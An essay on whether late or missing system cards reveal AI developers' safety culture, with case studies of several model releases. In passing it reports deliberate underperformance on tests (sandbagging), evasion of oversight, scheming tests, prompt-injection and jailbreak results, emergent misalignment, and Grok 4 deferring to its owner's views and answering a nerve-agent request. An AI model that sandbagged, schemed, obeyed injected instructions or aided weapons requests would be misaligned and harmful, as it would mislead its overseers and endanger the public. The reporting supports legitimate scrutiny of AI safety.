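# Late and Missing System Cards as an Indicator of Safety Culture at AI Developers

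## What a system card is and why its timing might matter

A system card is a public report in which an AI developer describes what a model can do, how the developer tested it for safety, what risks those tests revealed and which safeguards the developer added. Some developers call it a model card. Developers customarily publish the card on the day of the model's release, which is the first day people outside the developer and its testers can use the model.

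Developers do not always follow this custom. Google with Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI with GPT-4.1 and xAI with Grok 4 each published the system card after release or not at all. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that experts feared companies were backsliding on their safety promises. This interpretation treats a late card as a sign of a problem inside the company. It may be right, but it depends on assumptions about how developers test models, write cards and schedule releases.

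### From two pages to three hundred

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), a paper by a team mostly at Google, introduced the model card because developers were releasing image and language systems with almost no account of which people they worked for. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition failed to detect her face, and errors of this kind came to light only once the systems were in use. The paper proposed that every released model come with "short (one to two page) records" in nine sections: details of the model, intended use, relevant factors such as demographic groups, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. In the results section, the most important of the nine, a developer would report error rates separately by age, sex or skin type, and for combinations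 of these, because a single average could hide a failure. The team wrote two sample cards, one for a smile detector and one for a model that flags toxic comments.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposed that a card accompany each model, because people choosing a model otherwise had no way to understand its effects before using it. The paper therefore addressed timing only by implication, and it did not discuss dangerous capabilities.

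The term "system card" came from Meta. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema et al., 2022) proposed a document covering all the parts of a product and how they interact, and Meta published a prototype for ranking posts in the Instagram feed. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) argued that the same image classifier can flag harmful content in one product and recommend posts in another, so a card for the classifier alone leaves out most of what affects people.

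OpenAI then adopted the name but changed the contents. It wrote system cards for its image generators, and a footnote in its *DALL·E 3 System Card* credits both earlier kinds of card as inspiration. The system card appended to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows the change. It first describes safety challenges, such as convincing falsehoods and advice on illicit activity, and then the steps OpenAI took to prepare the model for deployment. OpenAI conceded in the card that its safeguards "remain brittle in some cases".

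Cards have since grown much longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April 2026, runs to about 245 pages. It begins with how the company reached its release decision, then covers tests of whether the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons or could automate AI research. Anthropic's safety framework requires both kinds of test. Such a framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The card next covers hacking ability, followed by a long assessment of whether the model acts against its developers' intentions, including whether it underperforms on purpose in tests. The last chapters cover whether the model might have interests that matter morally, and then the ordinary benchmark scores. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the card for two later Anthropic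 models, gives that card's length as 319 pages, and the reviewer admits to skipping parts.

Other developers divide the material differently. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is organized around malicious use and loss of control, with another section on dual-use capabilities. Google keeps its model cards brief and, according to Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page, puts the full results in separate safety reports. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) surveyed these formats in *Blueprints of Trust* and complained that the lack of a standard makes products hard to compare. It also makes the documentation hard to date, since an observer of a Google model must look for two documents and decide which one counts.

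### Safety culture and behavioral indicators

Safety culture means the shared priorities and habits that determine how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with other aims. For example, Anthropic was worried that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview might damage its internal systems, so for the first time it set aside 24 hours for an alignment review before letting staff use the model widely. One short delay doesn't establish a culture, but such delays would become part of one if staff came to regard them as normal, even when everybody wanted to use the model immediately.

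Outsiders rarely see decisions like that unless the company chooses to describe them. They rely instead on behavioral indicators, which are things an organisation visibly does, rather than what it says or what its staff report, that serve as evidence about its culture. Whether a company has published its safety evaluations is one such indicator. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) included it among 30 yes-or-no items used to score 16 companies on their promises to the US government. A company earned the point only if its own public documents showed that it had done the evaluations, so a company that ran them without disclosing them got no point.

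The lateness of a system card is the same kind of indicator and has the same limitation. It measures disclosure directly but gives only indirect evidence about testing.

### What developers promised before any law applied

Before California's SB 53 tied publication to deployment, developers had promised to report on their models, but few had a legal duty to do so. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to the eight voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The sixth was to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports were to include the safety evaluations (as far as a company could responsibly disclose them), the model's significant limitations, any unfair or biased treatment it might cause, and the results of adversarial testing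 to judge its "fitness for deployment".

That commitment sets no deadline for the report. It implies one for the tests alone, because testing a model's fitness for deployment makes sense only before deployment. The closest thing to a deadline for the report is in the preamble, which describes a duty to make products safe "before introducing them to the public" and explains that this means testing them and "making the results of those assessments public". A strict reader could stretch "before" to cover publication too, but a company could fairly reply that the preamble is not one of the eight commitments.

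The scope clause gives companies still more room to release models without a report. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought it notable that the July text explicitly targeted frontier models, covering only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Taken literally, this means a model that only equals a rival's best needs no report. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the comparison to the most advanced model the company itself had produced. Neither version covers a cheaper model released below a company's flagship. Wang and colleagues judged the wording of the commitments often vague and noted that nobody had set up a way to monitor them. Their list of signatories does not include xAI.

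xAI did sign the next set. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, whose text survives in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents. Here some dates do appear. The companies would assess the risks of their models at several stages, "including before deploying that model or system", and would publish a safety framework "by the upcoming AI Summit in France". The reporting clauses are looser. Signatories affirmed that they would "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations" and suitable uses, and paragraph VII commits them to "public transparency" on how they carry out their risk assessments, except where disclosure would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Neither clause has a date.

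A developer that tests a model before release and publishes the results six weeks after release has complied with the wording of both texts. Never publishing is harder to defend, at least for a model that the texts cover. But lateness alone does not clearly breach either promise, and anyone who treats it as evidence about a company needs a further argument.

### The inference from lateness to culture

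The argument needs three premises:

1. A developer that takes its own safety policy seriously finishes its safety tests before it decides to release.
2. Writing up the tests costs little beside running them.
3. The developer chooses the release date.

Suppose a careful developer has its test results by release day, can write them up with little effort, and can delay the launch a few days if the text isn't ready. If the card is still missing at launch, either the tests weren't finished or the developer had the results and put launch ahead of publishing them. Unfinished tests are the more serious fault, because the public is then using a model whose risks nobody has fully measured. In the other case, the developer may know its model well, but outsiders can't check. On release day, an outsider usually can't tell which has happened.

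The assumption about testing has good support in developers' own policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, compares twelve safety frameworks. Nine specify when evaluations take place, typically during training and both before and after deployment. Nine give conditions for halting a deployment, and a test result can prevent a launch only if it arrives beforehand. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes its contents as "pre-deployment evaluations", and Google told Fortune that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, although it had not yet published the card. If that is accurate, Google's card was late because publication was a lower priority. The support is weaker for xAI, Cohere and NVIDIA, whose frameworks METR did not count among the nine that specify when evaluations take place.

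The premise is false if a developer plans to test and release at the same time. OpenAI once did this with GPT-3, giving some companies commercial access while scholars were still probing the model for bias. Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI's policy team said in an article held by the AI Incident Database that the strategy had been "to have it happen in parallel", and that this might have to change. Under such a plan, a late system card shows only that the developer followed its schedule. One can object to the schedule, but the lateness adds no new information. Testing can also run late with less deliberate planning, when engineers keep changing a model until shortly before launch. Anthropic states that the tests in its Mythos Preview card come from the final snapshot of the model unless it says otherwise, and repeating tests on a final snapshot can push the last results close to release even if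 no one was careless.

The claim that a card takes little work to write was surely true of a two-page card, but it is the weakest of the three claims when the card runs to 319 pages. Somebody has to check hundreds of figures, agree on wording with outside testers, and decide which results would help an attacker. Corrections listed in the change logs suggest that it is hard to get all this right by launch day. One day after the Mythos Preview card came out, Anthropic removed a quotation that it had credited to the wrong model and corrected its account of an outside group's findings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, and on 22 September the company revised the card's health benchmark scores because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

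But the people who approve a release need a written account of the results anyway, so much of the draft should exist before launch. OpenAI also published the Astra card on release day, although it contained errors, which shows that a rich developer can publish on time. The premise could well be false for a company with a small safety staff, or one whose lawyers need weeks with the text after the launch decision. Even then, the company could publish a short card on release day and the full one later, so the work of writing explains a thin card better than it explains a missing one.

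The remaining premise is that developers control when they release a model. They have shown that they can delay or withhold their work. OpenAI slowed development before releasing GPT-6 Astra and, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research environments. Anthropic decided against general release of Mythos Preview. A company that can do this can also delay a release until the system card is ready. The premise would fail if somebody else set the date, for instance if a model leaked or a government ordered its release. A rival's launch puts pressure on a company to release, but the company still decides, and how it acts under that pressure is what "safety culture" refers to. The same applies when a product division overrules a safety team that wanted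 to wait, because the decision is still the company's.

### Two rival explanations

Even where the premises hold, late cards may have causes other than safety culture, such as release pace. A developer that ships a new model every few weeks must produce cards at the same rate, often with the same few people. If release pace fully explains lateness, then lateness should increase with the number of releases, and a slow developer's record of publishing cards on time would reflect little more than its slow pace.

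The other explanation is product strategy. A company may label a release "experimental" or "preview" and plan the card for the full launch, or it may regard a model as a variant of one it has already documented. OpenAI put its information on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in an appendix to the Astra card, where a search for separate documents would miss it. Until Mythos Preview, which received a card without a general release, Anthropic had published cards only for models it made generally available. If this explanation is right, much of the apparent lateness should disappear when delays are measured from the full launch and appendices count as cards.

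Neither pace nor labelling completely excuses a developer, because developers choose both. A company that always releases models faster than it can document them has, in effect, put speed ahead of documentation. Still, if lateness reflects culture, it should persist among developers with similar release schedules and labels, and it should occur alongside other signs that a developer gives safety low priority. If it reflects pace or labelling, it should mostly disappear in such comparisons.

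The measure is worth this trouble because the alternatives are hard to obtain. Staff surveys need the company's cooperation. Accidents bad enough to expose a company's priorities are hopefully rare, and a measure that depends on them is of little use in preventing them. Each large developer makes several releases a year, and for each one anybody can usually measure the delay by comparing the release date with the card's date. However, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) is dated only "February 2026", and Google reserves the right to update its cards from time to time. To measure a delay of a week there, an observer needs an archived copy of the page or a news report from the time.

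## Releases whose safety documents came late

In four well-known cases between May 2024 and August 2025, a developer published its system card three weeks to three months after release. Delays that long are easy to establish even when the exact day is uncertain. It is harder to find out whether the developer had finished its tests by release day. Later documents and statements help answer this for some of the four cases, but most of that evidence comes from the developers themselves.

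### GPT-4o: 87 days

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 as its new flagship model. It offered the model to free ChatGPT users and sold developers access at half the price of GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4o could process and produce speech, but OpenAI withheld those abilities at first, so the public could enter text and images and receive only text.

OpenAI's announcement, *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), has a short passage on safety. OpenAI had tested the model under its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to rate models from Low to Critical on hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomous action. The model was rated no higher than Medium in any category, and more than 70 outside experts had looked for risks. The company gave no test results but promised more details in a "forthcoming system card" covering every kind of input and output, including voice.

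OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) is thorough, but it is dated 8 August, 87 days after the model's release. By then, more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had tried to provoke harmful behaviour from the model. The card also gives scores from tests such as hacking challenges, of which the model solved 19% at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. Much of the card concerns voice. In rare cases during testing, for example, the model began imitating the user's voice, and OpenAI built a filter to end such conversations.

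OpenAI gave no reason for the delay beyond its plan to cover everything in one card. Waiting for the voice tests is a fair explanation for the late chapters on voice, but the only rating above Low was for text. OpenAI had compared the model's political articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers. The model was no more persuasive overall, but it was more persuasive than the writers in three of twelve comparisons, so its text rating just reached Medium, while voice was rated Low. People used the text model for almost three months before the card came out, and the announcement had told them only that no rating exceeded Medium.

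OpenAI had probably settled that rating before release. In the card, it described running the Preparedness tests throughout development, with "a final sweep before model launch". The announcement page now ends with a scorecard that rates each category and is marked as updated on 8 May 2024, five days before release. The page originally gave only the overall rating, and archived copies have no scorecard until late July. If the date on the scorecard is right, OpenAI had the category ratings before launch and withheld them for more than two months.

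Even if OpenAI finished the tests, it may have rushed them. Three people told the Washington Post, in an article that the Sun Journal reprinted, that some members of the safety team felt pressure to speed through a new testing protocol because OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date. The company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*, a summary of the same reporting, quotes a member of the preparedness team who conceded that the schedule was "squeezed" and that the company was rethinking its approach. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party*, company spokesman Lindsey Held acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. This account bears on safety culture more directly than the 87-day delay does, and the card's date could not have revealed it, because OpenAI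 could have published a card on time after the same hurried week.

Other tests continued after release. Outside testers worked on successive versions of the model from early March to late June, and some were still testing developers' access to it when OpenAI wrote the card. METR and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, began their assessments only after the text version was public, so their results could not inform the decision to release it. METR found no significant increase over GPT-4 in the ability to carry out long tasks unaided, and Apollo thought it unlikely that the model could scheme against its developers with catastrophic results.

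### Deep Research: 23 days

Deep Research is a ChatGPT tool that searches the web for up to half an hour and writes a report with citations. OpenAI released it to Pro subscribers on 2 February 2025, with a limit of 100 queries a month, and planned to extend it to users on the cheaper Plus plan in about a month if the safety checks went well. One day after launch, OpenAI wrote in an addendum to *Introducing deep research* (2025) that it had tested the underlying model, an early version of o3, and rated its risk Medium. It said it would publish a system card "when we widen access to Plus users".

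OpenAI released deep research to Pro subscribers on 2 February 2025. Plus users got access on 25 February, and the *Deep Research System Card* (2025) is dated the same day. The lag was 23 days for Pro subscribers and zero for everyone else. Pro subscribers were ordinary paying customers, so 2 February counts as the release date. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, which lists moves by OpenAI that worried safety experts, also uses that date. However, OpenAI had announced the delay with a condition attached, so anyone could check whether it kept to its plan, and it did.

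The card gave detailed results on prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides instructions in a web page to get the model to obey them. In one test, hidden instructions in material that included images made the model report a random location 18.5% of the time before OpenAI added its protections and 2.6% afterwards. The card also gave results on how well the tool followed OpenAI's rules on personal data. It complied on 96% of 55 hand-written test prompts with safeguards and 69% without them. Early users might well have wanted these figures, since the tool was built to read unfamiliar web pages and gather information, sometimes about named people.

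The card also showed that Deep Research was the first OpenAI model to get a Medium rating for cybersecurity. The addendum had given only the overall rating, and several earlier models had also been Medium overall, so a reader in early February could not have known that the cybersecurity rating had changed.

OpenAI said it carried out safety testing, Preparedness evaluations and an internal review before the Pro launch. It added that this work had shown it ways to improve its methods, and that it used the weeks before the wider release for more human probing and automated testing of selected risks. A small first release followed by further testing is a defensible way to introduce a product. OpenAI could still have published the first-round results on 2 February and added the later ones when they were ready.

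### Gemini 2.5 Pro: 22 days to a short card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 with the label "Experimental". In the announcement, *Gemini 2.5*, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer called it the company's most intelligent model and reported that it led LMArena, a public ranking based on users' preferences, by a significant margin (Kavukcuoglu, 2025). People could use the model in Google AI Studio, a site for trying Google's models, and paying subscribers could select it in the Gemini app. The post has benchmark results for science, mathematics and coding, but nothing on safety testing. Google updated the post the next day to add scores from one more benchmark.

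Google first explained the missing card on 2 April, when a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had carried out development tests and "assurance evaluations" before release, and that a report with more safety information and model cards was "forthcoming". It gave a second explanation the next day. *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt advanced AI development, reports that Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch there was no card because the company considered the release experimental. The two explanations are compatible, but the first implies that the card was merely slow to arrive, while the second implies that Google did not owe one yet.

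Google had still not published a card on 9 April, when Nolan and Kahn (2025) contrasted the release with the company's promises in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. Google had also not said whether it had submitted the model to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, or to its American counterpart. It had given the UK institute earlier generations of Gemini. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the reporters that nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into its safety later. Google maintained that it had examined the model's safety before release.

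According to PauseAI's timeline, the card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after release. By then Google was calling the model a preview, though PauseAI describes it as essentially the same as the experimental version. The card was six pages long and did not mention outside testers. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that he saw two possible explanations for the absence of important results, such as those from attempts to extract instructions for biological weapons. Either Google had released the model before finishing its safety tests and still had not finished them, or it had finished them but had a new policy of withholding the results until the model reached all its users.

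Google's statements partly support the second reading. The spokesperson said that the company would publish its fuller safety report "once per model family". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, quotes a similar passage from the card, in which Google said the next technical report would come after "the 2.5 series is made generally available". Under this policy, a model can be open to the public for months as an experiment or a preview before the full report is due. Bankston also warned that if Google reports once per family, it may publish nothing separate on versions adapted for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the model they come from.

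The policy does not explain everything, because Google kept adding to the card while the model was still a preview. On 28 April, 34 days after release, it added a mention of unnamed "third party external testers", according to PauseAI. By the time the Future of Life Institute reviewed the card, it had grown to 17 pages. About eight of them covered severe risks, with results on weapons, hacking, AI research and the model's ability to evade oversight, and half a page covered outside evaluations. If the rule had been to hold back all detailed results until general availability, the card would not have included those pages. Its growth does not show whether Google was still completing the tests during these weeks or only writing them up.

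According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, the longer report came out in late June, about three months after the experimental release. PauseAI complained that Google did not identify the outside testers, or state whether any government had taken part, in any of the technical reports it published between April and June.

At the end of August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, which accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it had made at the Seoul summit. They called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" and described the card as minimal. They asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, to publish its safety evaluations on a fixed timetable, and to name the governments and other outsiders who had tested each model, with the dates of their tests. The first request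 was aimed at the "experimental" label, which would no longer postpone Google's commitments once the public could use a model.

Google has consistently denied breaking its commitments. In April its spokesperson called any such suggestion "inaccurate". In August the company told Fortune that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous checks "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". Google had declined in April to say whether the institute had tested Gemini 2.5. The August statement did not include the date of the testing, but Google told Time magazine that it had shared the model with the institute only after the release on 25 March.

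Google has a good case that the report's timing broke no promise, since neither the White House text nor the Seoul text sets a deadline. Even PauseAI accuses Google only of violating the "spirit" of the promise to assess risks before deployment. PauseAI's more serious complaint is about the companies' promise to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in their risk assessments, if they do at all. For five months Google either avoided the subject or referred to unnamed testers, and its eventual answer named the institute without describing what it had tested. This clause has no deadline either, so Google could argue that it complied in August, but by then the information was of little use to people who had wanted to know in March whether anyone outside Google had examined the model.

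Because the British institute got access to this model only after release, it could not have found a problem in time to stop the launch. Google's spokesperson had first said that testing took place before release, but everything that statement listed could have been Google's own work.

### Grok 4: at least 34 days

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. As of 17 July it had published no system card, and it did not answer Fortune's questions about whether one existed or would appear, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The company had not published cards for earlier Grok models either, so a reader in July had no reason to think that this one was merely late. The card that eventually came bears the date 20 August. That puts the lag at 34 days or more, and at 50 days at most.

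Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called xAI's lack of reporting "reckless" and a departure from what other major developers did. He wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards. Marks works for a competitor, but a system card would ordinarily answer his questions. He also pointed out that users were already discovering odd behaviour. Grok 4 would search for Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own view on political subjects, including the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. xAI acknowledged this and said that Grok, reasoning that xAI had made it, looked up what the company or Musk might have said. xAI changed the model's instructions and published the changes.

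Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, denied that the company had done no safety testing. He wrote that it had run "dangerous capability evals", but he gave no results. Hendrycks and Marks could both be right, in which case xAI had results in July and had not shown them to anyone outside the company. xAI itself gave no explanation for the missing card.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a harsh review by AI Lab Watch, a site that follows AI companies' safety practices, describes what the card contained. xAI published the card together with a new safety framework. The company concluded that Grok 4 had strong capabilities in biology and chemistry and said it was relying on safeguards to prevent misuse. It reported that the model answered at most 1% of harmful queries, even when users tried to get round its refusals, though the figure was 14% on a separate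 test of harmful tasks. For hacking, xAI relied on outside testing that put the model below a human professional. xAI ran no tests for radiological or nuclear weapons, and the card did not address whether Grok could automate AI research.

The first version of the card credited some of this testing to the UK AI Security Institute. xAI summarized the institute as finding that Grok 4 without safeguards posed a plausible risk of helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, much as other leading models did. On 21 or 22 August, xAI deleted the passage and every other mention of the institute. AI Lab Watch found no announcement of the change, and the card still gave 20 August as the date of its last update. The reason is unknown and may be only a disagreement about permission to quote, but the deletion left readers unable to find out who had done the outside testing that the card still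 claimed.

These contents make xAI's silence in July look worse, because they directly concern Marks's question about safeguards. According to AI Lab Watch, Grok 4 had no meaningful safeguards when xAI released it. After the card was published, the model still complied with a plain request for instructions to make the nerve agent sarin, and stopped doing so some days later. If the tests Hendrycks mentioned were the biology and chemistry tests in the card, xAI knew about the danger in July and released the model without the protection it later said it relied on. If they were different tests, xAI measured the danger only after the public had the model. xAI might reply that other companies' models were equally risky, so Grok 4 added little risk. The evidence about safeguards also comes from informal trials by a critic, to whom xAI had not replied. Even so, neither possibility resembles a routine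 delay in writing up results.

### Which tests were finished?

| Model | Release | First card | Lag | Tests reportedly done before release | Tests known to have come later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days | Preparedness tests, according to OpenAI | Later rounds of outside testing; METR and Apollo |
| Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days | Safety and Preparedness tests, according to OpenAI | Further probing before the Plus release |
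| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days | Internal tests, according to Google | Testing by the UK AI Security Institute |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 34 to 50 days | Dangerous-capability tests, according to Hendrycks | Unknown |

Deep Research is the clearest case of finished tests left unpublished. OpenAI could state the overall rating a day after launch, but it tied the system card to a commercial step, the Plus release. It did more testing between the launch and the card's publication, but by its own account this added to an assessment that was already complete enough to support a launch.

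The facts suggest that OpenAI had finished testing GPT-4o's text model for dangerous capabilities but withheld the details until it could publish them with the voice results. The voice tests were unfinished in May, but that deserves no criticism because OpenAI had not yet released voice. The independent checks by METR and Apollo are different because they concerned a model the public was already using, and OpenAI had not arranged for them to happen before release.

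Outsiders can be confident only that the British institute had not tested Gemini 2.5 Pro when Google released it. To judge whether Google had completed its own tests for severe risks, they must rely on the spokesperson's statement. The statement deserves some weight, because a company would be unwise to tell reporters a lie that former employees could contradict. But it was vague, since "assurance evaluations" could mean the full set whose results later filled eight pages, or a smaller set that Google judged sufficient for an experimental release.

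Outsiders can tell least about the testing of Grok 4. The only evidence that it was tested before release is a post by an adviser, who did not identify the tests or give their results. Ranking the four releases by the length of the delay would give a different order from ranking them by the evidence of testing. The delay was longest for GPT-4o, although OpenAI eventually gave the fullest account of what it had tested and when. Gemini's delay was a day shorter than Deep Research's, but there is much better evidence that the tests of Deep Research were finished.

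## Releases for which developers said no separate card was due

Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" to explain why its card would come later. Developers have also argued that a release needed no card of its own. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, and it has treated its Pro versions as already documented models running with more computing power. Google at first said that its tests of an older model covered an upgrade to Gemini 3 Deep Think. If such reasons are correct, they support the product-strategy explanation. Each depends on a factual claim about the model, at least part of which outsiders can check.

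### GPT-4.1: "not a frontier model"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions, mini and nano, on 14 April 2025. At first only software developers could use them, through the API that connects OpenAI's models to other companies' products. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, consists mostly of benchmark scores and customers' experiences. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews most major AI releases, wrote in *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade* (2025) that he could not find anywhere that OpenAI had mentioned a safety concern about the model.

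After others also complained, OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, defended the decision in a post that appears in Windows Report's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT but drops an older model*. He wrote that GPT-4.1 introduced no new modalities (kinds of input or output, such as speech) or ways of interacting with the model, and that it "doesn't surpass o3 in intelligence". He called the safety considerations substantial but different from those of frontier models.

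OpenAI's reason for skipping the card would be a good one if it had already documented a model at least as capable as GPT-4.1 in every respect that matters for safety. The scores in the announcement allow a rough check. GPT-4.1 answered 66.3% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, against 75.7% for o1 and 77.2% for o3-mini, two of OpenAI's earlier reasoning models. It was further behind in competition mathematics. But on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real problems in software projects, it completed 54.6% of the tasks, against 33.2% for GPT-4o and 49.3% for o3-mini, and no model in OpenAI's table did better. However, o1 and o3-mini both beat GPT-4.1 on another programming benchmark, a set of exercises in several languages.

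Heidecke's comparison with o3 supports OpenAI's case better, but OpenAI released o3 two days after GPT-4.1, so outsiders couldn't make the comparison themselves when GPT-4.1 came out on 14 April. OpenAI did have grounds for it, because an early version of o3 already powered Deep Research, which had a card.

The argument also covers only what a model can do. A model below the frontier may still be easier to misuse than frontier models if its safeguards are weaker. OpenAI published some results on this in May, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and launched its Safety Evaluations Hub website. VentureBeat (2025) reported that GPT-4.1 scored 0.99 on standard tests of whether it avoids unsafe answers and 0.96 against human-written jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. On StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test, it scored only 0.23, behind o3 and the small GPT-4o-mini,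 a weakness that its coding scores would not have revealed. Neowin's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT following user demand* reported that the hub contained only a subset of OpenAI's safety evaluations when it opened.

Outsiders had noticed another weakness within days of the release. Mowshowitz quotes the researcher Jan Betley, who wrote that GPT-4.1 was "much better than 4o at getting emergently misaligned". Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that a model shows after further training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code.

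Mowshowitz thought GPT-4.1 added very little risk to what was already available, but he objected to having to assume this. He didn't know whether OpenAI had applied its usual safeguards successfully, and he pointed out that a cheaper and faster model can make some kinds of misuse practical or profitable for the first time. He complained that OpenAI hadn't offered even a sentence saying it had run its tests and found no added risk.

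OpenAI probably didn't break a promise here, because the White House commitments did not cover models below the industry frontier. But a lack of new capabilities is a better reason to publish a short card than to publish none, especially when the company's head of safety considers the safety questions substantial.

### OpenAI's Pro versions: the same model with more computing

OpenAI sells Pro versions of its reasoning models to people who will pay more and wait longer for the best possible answer. These versions have lacked their own system cards since at least o3-pro in 2025. On 5 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro together, with a system card that covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (Mahajan and a co-author, 2026) criticized the practice that month ("SOTA" means state of the art).

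OpenAI could hardly argue this time that the model was below the frontier. Its *Model Release Notes* describe GPT-5.4 as "a single frontier model", and by OpenAI's own figures the Pro version beat its main rivals on several benchmarks. It solved 83.3% of the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, compared with 77.1% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it was also better than both at finding obscure information on the web.

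The two critics found the problem by accident. While testing another model, they spent $6,000 running a set of biology research tasks on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking by mistake. The scores were higher than they expected. On questions about scientific figures, GPT-5.2 Pro without tools got 78.3%, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 with tools. They looked for OpenAI's own safety results for comparison and found that GPT-5.2 Pro, released on 11 December 2025, had no card either. Their best guess was that for about two months, the strongest public model for potentially harmful biology work had no published safety tests.

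A commenter replied that the Pro versions seem to use the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as the ordinary versions, with OpenAI's software running the model several times on the same question and selecting the best result. If the underlying model is safe to release even when an attacker builds software around it, OpenAI's software can't make it unsafe. According to the commenter, OpenAI had said something like this explicitly about o3-pro but only implied it for later versions. Mahajan and the co-author accepted that this was probably how Pro worked and added a prominent correction. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* supports the commenter's description. It describes GPT-5 Thinking Pro as a setting for GPT-5 Thinking that uses "parallel test time compute", meaning several lines of reasoning at once, and lists it as the successor to o3 Pro.

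A Pro version with the same weights as the ordinary version needs no separate card only if tests of the ordinary version already reflect what the Pro version can do. A developer can meet this condition by testing the model with as much computing power as its highest-paying customers get, or by showing that more computing power doesn't improve dangerous skills. Readers could easily confirm either one if the card stated how much computing power the tests used.

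OpenAI partly met this condition for GPT-5. It ran its biological tests on the Pro version as well because, as it explained in the card, parallel computing can raise scores on some evaluations and GPT-5 Thinking was already near the High threshold for biological risk. OpenAI thus accepted that the same weights can give different results on a danger test depending on how much computing they use. It also followed a reasonable rule of testing the stronger setting separately when the weaker one comes close to a threshold.

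The two critics found no public sign that OpenAI had done the same for GPT-5.4 Pro. One innocent explanation would be that OpenAI already protects the ordinary version as though it had reached the High threshold, so a somewhat better Pro score wouldn't change the safeguards. But nobody can rely on that explanation unless OpenAI confirms it.

The critics compared GPT-5.4 Pro with Google's and Anthropic's models, but the useful comparison is with GPT-5.4 Thinking, the model OpenAI had documented, because it would show how much the extra computing added. Outsiders could estimate this, as the commenter suggested, by asking GPT-5.4 Thinking the same question many times and having a model choose the best answer, though OpenAI's own software may use the full reasoning, which OpenAI hides. The critics thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI screens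 for requests about weapons.

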